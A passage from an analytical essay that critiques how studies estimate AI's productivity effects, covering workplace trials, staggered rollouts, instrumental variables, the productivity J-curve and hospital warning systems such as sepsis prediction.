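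A more direct test compares workers by how many of their close colleagues also had Copilot. If coordination was the obstacle, teams with more licenses should have changed their meetings more, and they did not. But each firm could buy only 300 licenses, and even in the half of the sample with the most licensed colleagues, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had one. The trial rarely gave Copilot to a whole team, so it provides little evidence of how a whole team would use it.

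The trial therefore provides good evidence of how AI alone affects individual habits, but none about its effect in a reformed organization. It also measured how people spent their time, not the value of what they produced. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, although random assignment and automatic logs leave little room for this to bias the measurements.

The best hint that organization matters is the difference in Copilot use between firms, which the researchers did not randomize. Workers with access used Copilot in 6% of weeks at one firm and in 75% at another. A worker's firm explained 26% of the variation in use, compared with 12% for the worker's earlier habits and less than 5% for the industry. Training and management may account for this, but firms also recruited their own participants, and some may have picked more enthusiastic workers.

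### Teaching startups to reorganize

Researchers can measure what organization adds by giving everyone the same AI and varying how they organize their work. *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, reports an experiment of this kind with 515 startups in an online accelerator program. All the startups received access to leading models and the same technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen 255 also attended weekly one-hour workshops on how AI-focused companies had reorganized their production. The other 260 spent that hour on standard startup methods, such as defining a target customer, according to Buteau's summary, *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*.

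The startups that heard about reorganizing found 44% more uses for AI than the others, an average of 8.8 compared with 6.1. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to acquire paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue. Their demand for outside capital was 39.5% lower, while their demand for labor did not change.

The trial held access to AI fixed but not its use, so these figures don't isolate the effect of reorganization. The preregistration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), describes workshops that urge founders to apply AI across the firm, build it into their products and rethink production around it, and it lists the number of AI uses as a primary outcome. Because founders received advice to use more AI together with advice to reorganize, the trial can't separate the effects of the two on revenue. Every startup also had access to AI,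 so both no-AI cells are empty, and the trial can't show how much of a reorganized startup's revenue depends on AI.

*Mapping AI into Production* presents the results as causal evidence that AI improves firm performance. That follows only if the workshops raised performance solely through AI, and some of the lessons could have helped a company that didn't use AI. One case study covered Ranger, a software-testing company whose founder began by doing the testing by hand for paying customers and put off raising capital. After hearing this, a founder might ask for less capital because Ranger had managed without it. The trial measured demand for capital by founders' own expectations, so part of the 39.5% fall in demand may reflect a change of opinion about fundraising.

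Buteau also reports that each additional use of AI raised revenue by an estimated 26%. This is not separate evidence, because the treated startups had 2.7 more uses on average, and a 26% increase compounded 2.7 times multiplies revenue by about 1.9, which is the original effect. The calculation attributes the whole difference in revenue to the number of AI uses, which is the assumption in question.

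The revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, a range that can include only about 25 of the 255 treated startups. Only about a third of all the startups had any revenue when the program began, and one participant went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten weeks. A few cases like that can double an average, so the typical startup probably gained much less than the average factor of 1.9. The preregistration also lists revenue as a secondary outcome. The 11-percentage-point rise in the share of startups with paying customers is stronger evidence that the workshops helped, because no single startup can change that share much.

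The estimate of large gains at the top compares the best performers in one group with the best performers in the other, and these need not be the startups that looked most promising at the outset. Nielsen reports in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* that the gains were not strongly concentrated among startups that were ahead at the beginning. Nielsen also describes the result as a 90% revenue advantage for startups that redesigned their workflows, but the experiment randomly assigned workshops, not redesigns, and some of the founders who attended surely redesigned very little.

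A third group of startups that studied how companies reorganize production, with no mention of AI, would have helped a great deal. Extra attention alone can't explain the difference, since the control workshops also gave startups an hour a week of business education. The results may not carry over to larger organizations, because the median team had four people and, as Buteau points out, founders of a company that size can rearrange its work over a weekend.

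### A prescribed procedure at a retailer

Reorganizing around AI can also go badly. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) put 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap into 194 pairs and gave each pair 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Everyone could use Microsoft Copilot. Half the pairs used it however they liked, while the other half had to meet by video, talk the plan through, and ask Copilot to draft the document from a transcript of their conversation.

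An AI model graded the plans out of 22 points. Pairs under the prescribed procedure averaged 10.7 and the other pairs averaged 15.6, a difference of 4.96 points with an interval from 3.2 to 6.7. Of the 97 pairs under the procedure, 71 handed in a plan, compared with 93 of the 97 other pairs. Comparing only the finished plans could mislead if the pairs who didn't finish were unusual, so Farach and colleagues recalculated the difference under extreme assumptions about those pairs. It stayed between 3.3 and 7.0 points.

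The grader tended to give longer documents higher scores, and pairs who worked freely wrote 740 words on average, against 454 for pairs who followed the procedure. Adjusting for length shrinks the score difference to 3.3 points, but this may overcorrect. If the procedure shortened the plans by leaving pairs too little time to write, length is a mediator, and analysts should not adjust for it.

The timing of the sessions is a more serious problem. All the pairs who worked freely did so in the morning, and all those under the procedure worked in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues argue that afternoon tiredness is too weak to explain such a large difference, which seems right. They acknowledge that a technical or logistical problem in the afternoon is harder to rule out, and the partners in many afternoon pairs could not connect with each other.

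Within the afternoon group, pairs who met and used Copilot jointly averaged 12.5, pairs who never managed to meet averaged 12.3, and pairs who met but used Copilot separately averaged 9.8. Pairs who could not carry out the procedure therefore scored about the same as those who did, and both scored well below the morning pairs, who averaged 17.2 in the same comparison. This suggests that something common to the afternoon group, more than joint drafting itself, lowered the scores, perhaps time spent on a cumbersome procedure or on trying to connect. It is only a hint, because the pairs were not randomly assigned to these subgroups. Farach and colleagues interpret the spread differently, as a sign that the procedure mattered.

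Later the same day, each employee was asked to write a document alone. The afternoon group had been trained to treat AI as a "thought partner", while the morning group had received ordinary training in Copilot's features. The afternoon group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the morning group 17.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the afternoon group got a perfect score, 77% against 62%, but Farach and colleagues chose that comparison after seeing that most scores were at the maximum. Fewer than half of the afternoon group submitted a document, so this result is weak.

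Reforms, then, vary in what they involve and in their effects. The startup founders saw examples and had weeks to choose what to change, while the Gap employees had half an hour to follow a procedure someone else had designed. Freedom to choose and time to learn may explain why one trial found a gain and the other a loss, but the trials also differed in almost everything else. Everyone at Gap had Copilot, so the trial didn't test the procedure without AI. Such a test may not be possible, because the procedure relied on AI to draft a plan from the transcript.

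### Crossing AI with teamwork

A trial at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble tested all four combinations of working with or without AI and alone or in a pair. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) reported on 776 professionals randomly assigned to these conditions. Each pair combined a commercial specialist with someone from research and development. The journal version analyzes 791 people, including 15 with incomplete surveys.

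Each person or pair spent a day in 2024 developing an idea for a real need in their own business unit. Experts rated the 550 proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. The table shows average quality, in standard deviations above the average for people working alone without AI, and the percentage of proposals that ranked in the top tenth overall.

| | Alone | In a pair |
|---|---|---|
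| No AI | 0 (5.8%) | 0.245 (9.5%) |
| AI | 0.373 (7.7%) | 0.392 (15.0%) |

If working in a pair counts as the reform, the effect on proposal quality is 0.373 for AI alone, 0.245 for the reform alone and 0.392 for both together. The interaction is 0.392 − 0.373 − 0.245 = −0.226. AI raised the quality of a pair's proposal by only 0.147, compared with 0.373 for a lone worker's. Combining the published standard errors gives a rough 95% interval for the interaction of −0.55 to +0.10. The estimate suggests that AI and a colleague partly replace each other, but the interval includes zero, so the two gains may simply add up.

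The ideas people proposed offer some evidence of how AI might replace a teammate. Without AI, research staff working alone tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared, as if AI had supplied some of the knowledge a teammate would have brought. The journal version estimates that about 60% of AI's benefit to lone workers came from replacing what a teammate does, and describes this estimate as indicative. The 60% is the interaction divided by 0.373, so it is just as uncertain as the interaction, and its interval includes zero.

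The sign of the interaction also depends on the outcome measured. For the share of proposals in the top tenth, AI alone added 1.9 percentage points, a colleague alone added 3.7 and both together added 9.2, so the interaction was +3.6 points. The journal version describes a "unique synergy" between AI and teamwork in producing the best proposals. Such a synergy would matter to a company that cares only about its few best ideas, but there is no good evidence yet that it exists. Only about 19 of the 126 pairs with AI reached the top tenth, and a rough interval for the interaction runs from −6 to +14 points.

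Calling the pair a reform is also questionable. Procter & Gamble normally develops products in small teams that mix commercial and research staff, so the pair without AI is the old organization, and letting people work alone would be the reform. With the columns swapped, the AI-only effect is 0.147, which is not statistically significant, and the reform-only effect is −0.245. The joint effect is 0.373 − 0.245 = 0.128, and the interaction becomes +0.226. AI and solo work would then be complements, on the same data that made AI and teamwork look like substitutes. Under either label, one person with AI did about as well as two people without it, using half the staff time.

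Participants who received AI also got an hour of training in how to use it and a list of suggested prompts, so the AI condition included a small organizational change. Only 38% used the prompts, and the others did just as well, so the prompts probably contributed little. The training may have contributed more, but the trial can't separate its effect from the tool's.

None of the four groups tried a procedure designed around AI. Every person or pair wrote five ideas and then chose one to develop. AI improved the ideas, but pairs without AI picked their own best idea more often, about half the time compared with about 37% for those with AI. A team that wrote its ideas with AI and chose among them without it might therefore have done better than any group in the trial. The pairs were mostly strangers working by video for a single day, so a trial with established teams could have different results.

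### Different models for the same job

All these trials compare work with AI to work without it. A company that already uses AI will more often ask whether to replace its model with a better one, and the trials provide only incidental evidence on that. At Procter & Gamble, participants in the July workshop had GPT-4o while earlier ones had GPT-4, and the results were consistent across workshops. But which model participants had depended on the workshop date, so the model's effect can't be separated from the effects of other differences between workshops. METR's returning developers had much better tools in the later trial, but they also had lower pay and new habits.

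A cleaner test would assign models at random and keep the job the same. *AI Agents and Entrepreneurial Performance*, a preregistered trial, comes close. Teams of founders at a two-day hackathon get either unrestricted access to advanced AI agents or only basic AI assistance. Because both groups have some AI and the same two days, the difference in what they build will show the value of the more capable package. It won't isolate the model's effect, because the groups also differ in how much AI they may use, and because an agent also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and memory and lets it carry out a task.

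Even a trial that changed only the model would combine the effect of the better model with the effect of people learning to ask more of it. To separate these effects, researchers need another four-cell design, in which they run the instructions written for each model through both models. Suppose the old model scores 50 with its own users' instructions, and the new model scores 60 with those same instructions and 70 with the instructions its own users wrote. Half of the 20-point gain would then come immediately with the upgrade, and the other half only after people had adapted. If the old model scored 52 with the newer instructions, adapting would add little without the upgrade, so the two would be complements. This design works for tasks in which one instruction produces one result. In a long exchange with an agent, each request depends on the last reply, so researchers can't simply replay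 the requests on another model.

Comparing two models is also more practical than comparing AI with no AI, because nobody has to work without AI. The developers who turned METR down might well have agreed to spend half their time with last year's model. But as the gap between the two models grows, developers will have more reason to refuse this arrangement too, or to save their best tasks for the newer model.

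## Company records and surveys

Most companies buy AI tools and hand them out in whatever order is convenient, without running a trial. Researchers later work from payroll data, activity logs and survey answers, so they have to find a comparison group instead of creating one. Each way of finding one lets the effects of organizational change bias the estimate in a different way.

### Staggered rollout

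A company that introduces a tool over several months temporarily has two groups of workers, those with the tool and those still waiting for it. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed. If workers who get the tool go from 10 tasks a day to 14, while the others go from 8 to 9, the estimated effect is 4 − 1 = 3 tasks a day. The initial gap between the groups doesn't affect the estimate. The key assumption is parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Chen and Stratton also made this assumption about their firms.

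Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, used this method on 5,172 customer-support agents at a large US software firm, the source of the 15% gain mentioned earlier. The tool read customers' chats and suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. Most of the rollout took place in late 2020 and early 2021. The main regression was

y(i,t) = δ(t) + α(i) + β·AI(i,t) + γ·X(i,t) + error

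Here y is the number of issues agent i resolved per hour in month t, α is the agent's usual level, and X is the agent's experience. δ captures anything that affected everyone that month, such as tax season. AI is 1 once the agent has the tool, so β is the tool's effect. β was 0.30 issues an hour, on a base of 1.97. Without the terms for individual agents and their experience, it was 0.47, or 24%. So more than a third of that larger estimate reflected which agents had the tool rather than the tool's effect. Agents who eventually got the tool resolved 2.0 issues an hour before they had it, compared with 1.7 for those who never did.

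The order of the rollout depended largely on scheduling. Two employees of the AI supplier ran all the training sessions alongside their other work, and managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that someone was always there to answer customers. Managers could still have sent their most promising agents first. To check for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced each agent's own start date with the date the first person on the agent's team started. The estimate rose to 0.55, so favoritism probably did not inflate the original figure. The firm had also run a randomized pilot with about 50 agents, but the researchers could not identify its control group. They instead compared the 22 treated agents with all their untreated colleagues, which produced similar results but lost most of the benefit of randomization.

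The firm changed very little else when it introduced the tool. Agents attended a three-hour online session before they got access and had no further training on it. Their managers coached them weekly whether or not they had the tool. The 15% gain is therefore the combined effect of the tool and the session. The session probably explains little of it, because all users attended one, yet the fifth of agents who followed the fewest suggestions gained about 10% and the fifth who followed the most gained close to 25%. This isn't proof, since agents who follow more suggestions may differ in other ways. The supplier trained the model on the firm's archive of past chats, which were labeled by outcome, with the top performers marked. Many companies lack such an archive, and they have no good reason to expect a 15% gain.

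Other rollouts come with more reform, and the method can then give quite different estimates. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example has two identical departments that each report on 100 scans a day, and gives the AI to one of them. If nothing else changes, the estimated effect is 10 more scans a day. If the sorting desk opens in both departments that month, the department with AI gains 60 and the other gains 15, so the estimate is 45. If the desk opens only in the department with AI, the estimate is 60. The monthly term in the regression removes the effect of a shared reform only if the reform helps people with and without AI equally, which it doesn't when AI and the reform are complements.

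The last case is the risk already noted for Chen and Stratton's comparison of whole firms. This risk is smaller among the support agents, because people with and without the tool worked in the same teams under the same managers.

An ordinary regression can underestimate an effect that grows over time, because it partly compares new users with people who already have the tool and are still improving. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with methods that avoid such comparisons, and most of these gave larger estimates.

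### Instruments and long panels

When the firms that adopt AI differ from the rest in ways nobody recorded, researchers look for an instrument, something that makes adoption more likely but affects results in no other way. The estimate is a ratio:

effect of AI = (difference in results between firms with and without the push) / (difference in their AI use)

McElheran and colleagues applied this to US manufacturing plants, using a 2021 census survey. Their instrument was whether the plant's manager had left "lack of AI expertise" off the list of barriers to adoption. Plants whose managers left it off used about 8% more AI, other things equal. Using this instrument, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the index of AI use made a plant 44% less productive, after allowing for labor, capital and other inputs. In an ordinary regression, the estimated loss was 1.33%.

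The 44% applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the sample, so it is less alarming than it looks. These plants were 60% less likely than average to be highly digitized and 48% less likely to share a site with their company's headquarters. Companies that would have adopted AI anyway, hiring experts if necessary, don't affect the estimate. The result therefore mostly concerns factories that adopt AI without the data systems to support it.

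The ratio also magnifies errors. If the 8% means 0.08 standard deviations of AI use, the estimate is a productivity difference of about 5% between plants with and without the barrier, multiplied by 12.5. That difference could have another cause. For example, a manager who has never looked into AI may not notice that the plant lacks experts, while a more alert manager reports the gap. The plants "without the barrier" would then be slightly worse run, and the method would attribute their lower productivity to AI.

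To check whether the instrument is picking up bad management, McElheran and colleagues control for management practices and employees' education. They also look at custom-order workshops and single-plant companies, where the instrument hardly changes AI use. If bad management explained the result, productivity should vary with the instrument there too, but they found only small, statistically insignificant differences. This makes the productivity loss more believable, though not its exact size.

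An instrumental-variable estimate of AI's effect includes the effects of any organizational changes that adopting AI causes. Plants that adopted AI because of the instrument also bought more industrial robots, cut staff and, if they were old, let management routines lapse. The estimate is right for an owner who wants to know what buying AI leads to, but it is little help in judging how well the algorithms worked.

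The share of the losses attributed to lost routines also depends on whether losses are measured in logarithms or percentages. The figure given earlier, about a third of the losses at older plants, comes from an April 2025 draft by McElheran and colleagues, and the December version puts it at about half. Both shares can be calculated from the December numbers. Lost routines account for a fall of about 0.40 in the logarithm of productivity, out of a total of 1.13, which is 35%. Converted to percentages, that is a 32% loss out of a 68% loss, or 47%. The overall loss may have shrunk between drafts for a similar reason. The April draft gave it as about 60 percentage points, and the December estimate is −0.587 on the log scale, which corresponds to a 44% fall.

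A long panel follows the same firms for years and needs no instrument. Each firm is compared with itself, so permanent differences between firms don't bias the estimate. In a panel of about 55,000 manufacturers, McElheran and colleagues found that greater AI use by 2017 was associated with a productivity loss of about 2% since 2012, when they assume practically no firms used AI. The five-year gap is a weakness because a firm can replace its management, machines and product line in that time. The estimated effect of AI includes the effects of any such changes that came with it and aren't in the controls.

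### The productivity J-curve

In the same panel, manufacturers that used AI by 2017 and were still in the data in 2021 had by then grown faster in sales, employment and output per worker. Economists call this pattern of losses followed by gains a productivity J-curve, after the shape of the graph. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who proposed it in 2021, explained it largely as a measurement problem.

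Suppose a company has 100 employees who together make 100 units a day, and it installs an AI system that raises output by 5 units. In the first year, ten employees spend their time redesigning procedures, which lowers output by 10 units a day, to 95. In the second year, they return to their usual jobs and the new procedures add 8 units, so output is 113, while the payroll shows 100 employees in both years.

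AI contributed 5 units in both years, but an analyst who looks only at output per employee will conclude that it lowered productivity by 5% in the first year and raised it by 13% in the second. The accounts record the redesign as a cost in the first year and leave out the asset it created, which is a better way of working. In the second year they include what the asset produces but still leave out the asset, so the analyst credits its output to AI. An evaluation can therefore understate or overstate AI's contribution, depending on when it takes place.

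McElheran and colleagues think the early losses in manufacturing were real disruption and not primarily mismeasurement. Their best evidence is that stocks of half-finished goods rose at plants that adopted AI, as one would expect if production was no longer running smoothly. Profits fell by about $11 million at the average plant, roughly its entire profit, but this is less informative because spending on redesign lowers profits whether or not it creates a valuable asset.

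The evidence for the upward part of the curve is weaker. The growth figures leave out firms that adopted AI and then went out of business, so if AI ruined the weakest adopters, the average would overstate growth among all adopters. The period also includes the pandemic, which digitally advanced firms may have handled better than others even without AI. And because the data don't record the year of adoption, nobody can say how long the dip lasts.

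Managers can also use the J-curve to excuse any loss by calling it an investment. The J-curve predicts a payoff only if the company is building something during the dip, so an evaluator should ask for the hours spent on redesign, the retraining records and evidence of new data systems. If a company bought licenses, changed nothing else and lost money, the loss is not clearly part of a J-curve.

### Interaction regressions

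If the payoff depends on reform, companies that reform more should gain more from AI. An interaction regression tests this with one extra term:

log y = a + b·AI + c·R + d·(AI × R)

where R measures reform, such as spending on training. If AI and R are both either 0 or 1, b is the AI-only effect, c is the reform-only effect and d is the interaction, all on a log scale. The regression fills in the four cells from firms that chose their own cell.

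Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, studied more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States and found that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4%, with larger gains at medium and large firms. Gains were also larger at firms that spent more on training and on software and data. According to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, the gain from AI was 5.9% larger for each additional percentage point that firms spent on training, and 2.4% larger for each point that went to software and data. Read literally, the 5.9% figure would raise the effect only from 4% to about 4.2%. If it is in percentage points, the effect would more than double, so the figure needs checking against the regression table before use.

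The 4% estimate relies on an instrument. Aldasoro and colleagues matched each European firm with US firms of the same sector and size that had similar investment, innovation, finance and management practices, and used the US firms' AI adoption rate in place of the European firm's own decision. This removes the effect of events particular to one firm, such as a good year that paid for an AI project, but it may not remove the effect of management quality. Well-run European firms are matched with well-run US firms, which presumably adopt more AI, so the instrument partly measures good management unless the regression controls for those practices.

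AI raised productivity by 4% in Europe and lowered it in US factories, probably partly because the surveys counted different things. The European survey asked about "big data analytics and AI" together, while the US survey separated AI, which 23% of plants used, from older predictive analytics, which 65% used. The European figure also measures output per worker, and Aldasoro and colleagues trace the gain to capital deepening, meaning that adopters had more capital per worker. The US figures mostly adjust for capital.

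The problem that Athey and Stern raised also applies to the interaction terms, because companies choose how much to train and an instrument for AI adoption does not correct for that choice. A company may, for instance, train heavily because its AI project is going well. If AI adoption were effectively random, d would correctly show that AI works better at companies that train more, which would help a vendor find promising customers. But it would not show that a company with little training could raise its gains by training more. Showing that would require training to be effectively random too.

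Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records. Some employers had made a milder kind of reform by encouraging workers to use chatbots. Many more workers used chatbots at these employers, and users reported greater benefits. Yet the average reported saving was only about 3% of working time, and there was no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours. The survey is weak evidence that encouragement makes chatbots more useful, because employers may encourage them where they suit the work, and workers whose boss has praised a tool may be readier to say it helps. The earnings result also doesn't show how productive the workers became, since employers can keep the gains.

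In some studies, AI is expected to cause the organizational change. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) measured firms' AI investment by the number of AI-skilled people employed. They found that investment was associated with productivity growth in recent years but not over the previous decade. They trace the gains to organization capital, a firm's lasting knowledge of how to produce efficiently, which they measure from workers' job descriptions. The gains came from AI-skilled jobs that involve building this knowledge.

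On this account, organization capital is a mediator, and the gains that pass through it count as part of AI's contribution. The evidence fits another account equally well, in which firms that are getting better at organizing themselves hire AI specialists to help. Organization capital would then be partly a confounder. The two accounts are hard to separate with this measure, because a specialist who redesigns a firm's workflow counts both as AI investment and as a builder of organization capital. The timing is ambiguous too, since a decade without gains followed by a few good years could reflect either a J-curve or a decade of mediocre AI followed by much better models.

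Using job records from more than 16,000 US companies, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) found in *AI Spillover is Different* that firms gained from hiring AI workers if those workers came from companies with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experiments. Hiring from other companies brought little benefit. Workers may well learn things at flat, experimental companies that they can use elsewhere, but these companies may also attract better engineers to begin with. One of the instruments uses state rules on whether employees may join a competitor. These rules affect who moves, but they can't remove differences in whom flat and hierarchical companies originally hired.

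### Taking the AI away

During an outage, an organization loses the model for an hour but keeps its procedures, staff and training. In the four-cell notation, it moves from Y(1,1) toward Y(0,1), the cell that company records almost never contain. If staff carry on sensibly without the model, the drop in output equals the AI effect under reform, which is 45 scans a day in the hospital example.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used outages of the AI customer-support tool to see how agents performed without it. On September 10, 2020, for example, an engineer's test crashed the system, and the share of chats without any suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. Compared with before the rollout, chats were 10 to 15% shorter when the tool was working and 15 to 25% shorter during outages. At face value, then, agents didn't slow down when they lost the AI.

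The outage estimates are noisy, and the customers who wrote in during outages may have had simpler problems. The pattern over time is more informative. Agents who had used the tool for only a month were hardly faster during an outage than they had been before the rollout, while those with three months' exposure were clearly faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely, and not among those who usually ignored them. The agents had apparently learned from the tool. (The outage data cover only how long chats lasted, so they can't show whether the agents solved as many problems.)

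Some of AI's effect comes through what people learn from it, and they keep that learning when the AI is unavailable. The drop in performance during an outage therefore measures only what the AI contributes at that moment. For the support agents, counting only that drop would leave out much of AI's effect.

In other workplaces, disruption can exaggerate AI's measured effect. Suppose a programmer finishes 10 tasks an hour with AI and 8 without. If the service fails for an hour and she answers email until it returns, the records show a loss of 10 tasks, although AI added only 2. She may also do some of the postponed work later that day. As in the hospital example, a company that has lost staff or skills since adopting AI may lose more in an outage than it gained from adopting AI.

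Outages caused by heavy use are also a problem, because they coincide with the busiest hours, when output is unusual anyway. The engineer's test is a better case, since its timing presumably had nothing to do with what customers were asking that morning.

A national ban would last longer and affect every firm in the country, so researchers could use firms across the border for comparison. Companies would have time to find a fallback, so waiting and confusion should exaggerate the AI's value less. But some people would get around the ban or switch to a permitted model, so the comparison would understate that value.

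### Good managers who adopt early

Early adopters of AI differed from other firms. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that fewer than 6% of US firms used AI in 2017, but most very large ones did. Among startups, AI users more often had venture capital, recent process improvements and plans for rapid growth. Controlling for these traits weakened the link between AI use and revenue growth but did not eliminate it. *Artificial Intelligence* (Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey, 2026) found that adoption in European industries is also correlated with digital skills and organizational capital. A skeptic can therefore argue that AI use is mostly a sign of good management, and that the management is responsible for the gains attributed to AI.

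A long panel, which tracks the same firms over many years, can separate AI's effect from that of good management if the management advantage is constant. If a firm is always 10% more productive than its rivals, comparing its productivity before and after it adopts AI removes that advantage from the estimate. But if its managers raise productivity by 2% every year, that improvement continues after the AI arrives and looks like AI's effect.

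| Method | Can it tell AI from good management? | How management can still get in |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered rollout within one firm | Mostly, since people with and without AI share the same managers | Managers give AI first to workers who are about to improve |
| Staggered rollout across firms | Only if early and late adopters were on the same path | Better-run firms adopt early and reorganize at the same time |
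| Long panel of firms | Constant quality yes, improving quality no | Managers who are already raising productivity also buy AI |
| Instrument | Yes, if the instrument has nothing to do with management | The push reflects how well a firm is run |
| Interaction regression | Usually not | Good managers adopt AI, train staff and get more out of both |
| Outage | Yes, since the managers are the same an hour later | Good managers have a better fallback, which makes AI look less valuable |

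The skeptic's argument weakens findings of gains more than findings of losses. If better-managed factories adopt AI first, a simple comparison should overstate AI's benefit, yet McElheran and colleagues found a small loss even in their ordinary regression. They also found that only some good management practices went with more AI use. Factories that monitored production closely used more AI, while those that tied pay and promotion to performance used less. Factories that were more productive in 2019 did not use more AI in 2021, and on some measures used less. However, some of the factories using AI in 2021 may already have had it by 2019 and been in the productivity dip, in which case their low productivity resulted from adoption and doesn't show which factories adopt.

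## Clinical trials and hospital deployments

Hospitals keep better records of results than most companies do, including deaths and when each patient received each drug. Some have also assigned AI tools at random. But a prediction helps patients only if someone acts on it, so even a good hospital trial usually measures the combined effect of a model and the people who respond to it.

### From a prediction to a patient

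Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors treat with antibiotics, ideally as early as possible. A system that predicts sepsis helps a patient only if the model identifies that patient, the alert reaches someone who believes it and acts on it, and the treatment works better because it came early.

Suppose 100 patients a year would die of sepsis under existing care. If a model flags 80 of them, staff act early on half of those alerts, and early treatment saves a fifth of the patients who get it, the system saves 8 lives. A better model that flags 90 would save 9. Persuading staff to act on three-quarters of the original model's alerts would save 12. Because these rates multiply, a better model saves more additional lives where staff act on more alerts, which makes the AI and the organizational change complements.

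A test of diagnostic skill measures only the first step of this chain. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, order tests and check each other's reasoning. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

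These gaps are large, and they are good evidence that the system diagnoses written cases better than generalists do. However, the study was a simulation and did not establish patient outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The physicians' scores also depended on their working conditions. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that physicians without reference materials scored 22%, so if the two groups of physicians were alike, textbooks and internet searches added 14 points. The same article cites an objection from TechCrunch that real hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams. The AI would therefore not be replacing a generalist working alone. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

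### Warning systems with and without AI

Much of the evidence from actual patient care concerns systems that warn staff when a patient is getting worse. Different hospitals have tried different combinations of AI and reform, so readers may be tempted to use separate studies to compare AI alone, reform alone, both, and neither.

A hospital in Ribeirão Preto, Brazil, introduced a rapid-response team without using AI. The team was a doctor and nurses who came when a ward patient deteriorated. Nurses recorded vital signs every six hours, the record system combined them into a simple score, and a score of four or more put an alert on a screen at the nursing station. Silva, Moroço and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical impact of implementing a rapid-response team*, compared the two years before the team started with two years afterwards. In-hospital mortality fell from 7.78% to 6.47%.

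Silva and colleagues acknowledge that something else may have changed in the meantime. They also cite two trials that randomly assigned such teams to groups of patients, and neither found a fall in mortality. Those trials probably covered lower-risk wards, so they don't refute the Brazilian result, but they are a reason to be wary of it.

Other reforms without AI have had mixed results. Rehmani, Memon and Al-Gammal (2014), in *Implementing a Collaborative Sepsis Protocol on the Time to Antibiotics*, report that the average time from recognizing severe sepsis to giving antibiotics fell from 140 to 68 minutes at a Saudi emergency department after it introduced a sepsis protocol. Suttapanit, Dangprasert and colleagues (2022), in *The Ramathibodi early warning score as a sepsis screening tool*, report that screening patients with a simple early warning score in Bangkok did not speed up antibiotics.

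How an alert reaches staff may matter as much as what triggers it. Westphal, Pereira and colleagues (2018), in *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis*, followed another Brazilian hospital for ten years. The median time from triage to diagnosis fell from over 19 hours to under 13 after staff began actively looking for cases, and to about 2 after the system began sending alerts automatically to the hospital's telephone service. Other changes at the hospital over those ten years may also have contributed.

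A 2023 trial at Inha University Hospital in South Korea came closest to testing AI without organizational change. The hospital added a deep-learning score, which predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs, to its patient records. It trained staff to use the score and had its existing rapid-response team review the alerts, but it hired no one and did not require staff to act. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,906 admissions triggered an alert, and that staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 1,409 of them. Cardiac arrest followed in 1.06% of those 1,409 admissions and in 2.07% of the other admissions with alerts.

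Both groups had the AI, so this trial can't show what the AI added. It compares alerts that staff acted on with alerts they didn't. To measure the effect of the AI alone, the researchers would have needed a comparison group of similar patients whose scores nobody saw.

UC San Diego introduced AI and changes to how staff worked together. COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that predicts sepsis a few hours ahead, went live in two emergency departments in December 2022. In about six months of preparation, the hospital formed a team from several professions, surveyed nurses, ran teaching sessions and had physicians review the model's predictions before anyone else saw them. It sent the alerts to nurses because they open patients' charts more often than doctors do, and it gave the nurses frequent feedback.

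*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that 9.5% of sepsis patients died in the five months after the sepsis model's launch. A statistical model trained on the earlier period predicted 11.4%, so the estimated reduction is 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.5. But mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points, more than half of the estimated effect, come from the forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. That forecast is plausible, since the five months included a winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse.

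Boussina and colleagues say that no other quality initiative was running at the time. This addresses outside confounders but not the project's own training and feedback. Some of the preparation took place before the launch, so if the teaching sessions helped patients immediately, the baseline already includes part of the reform's benefit. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

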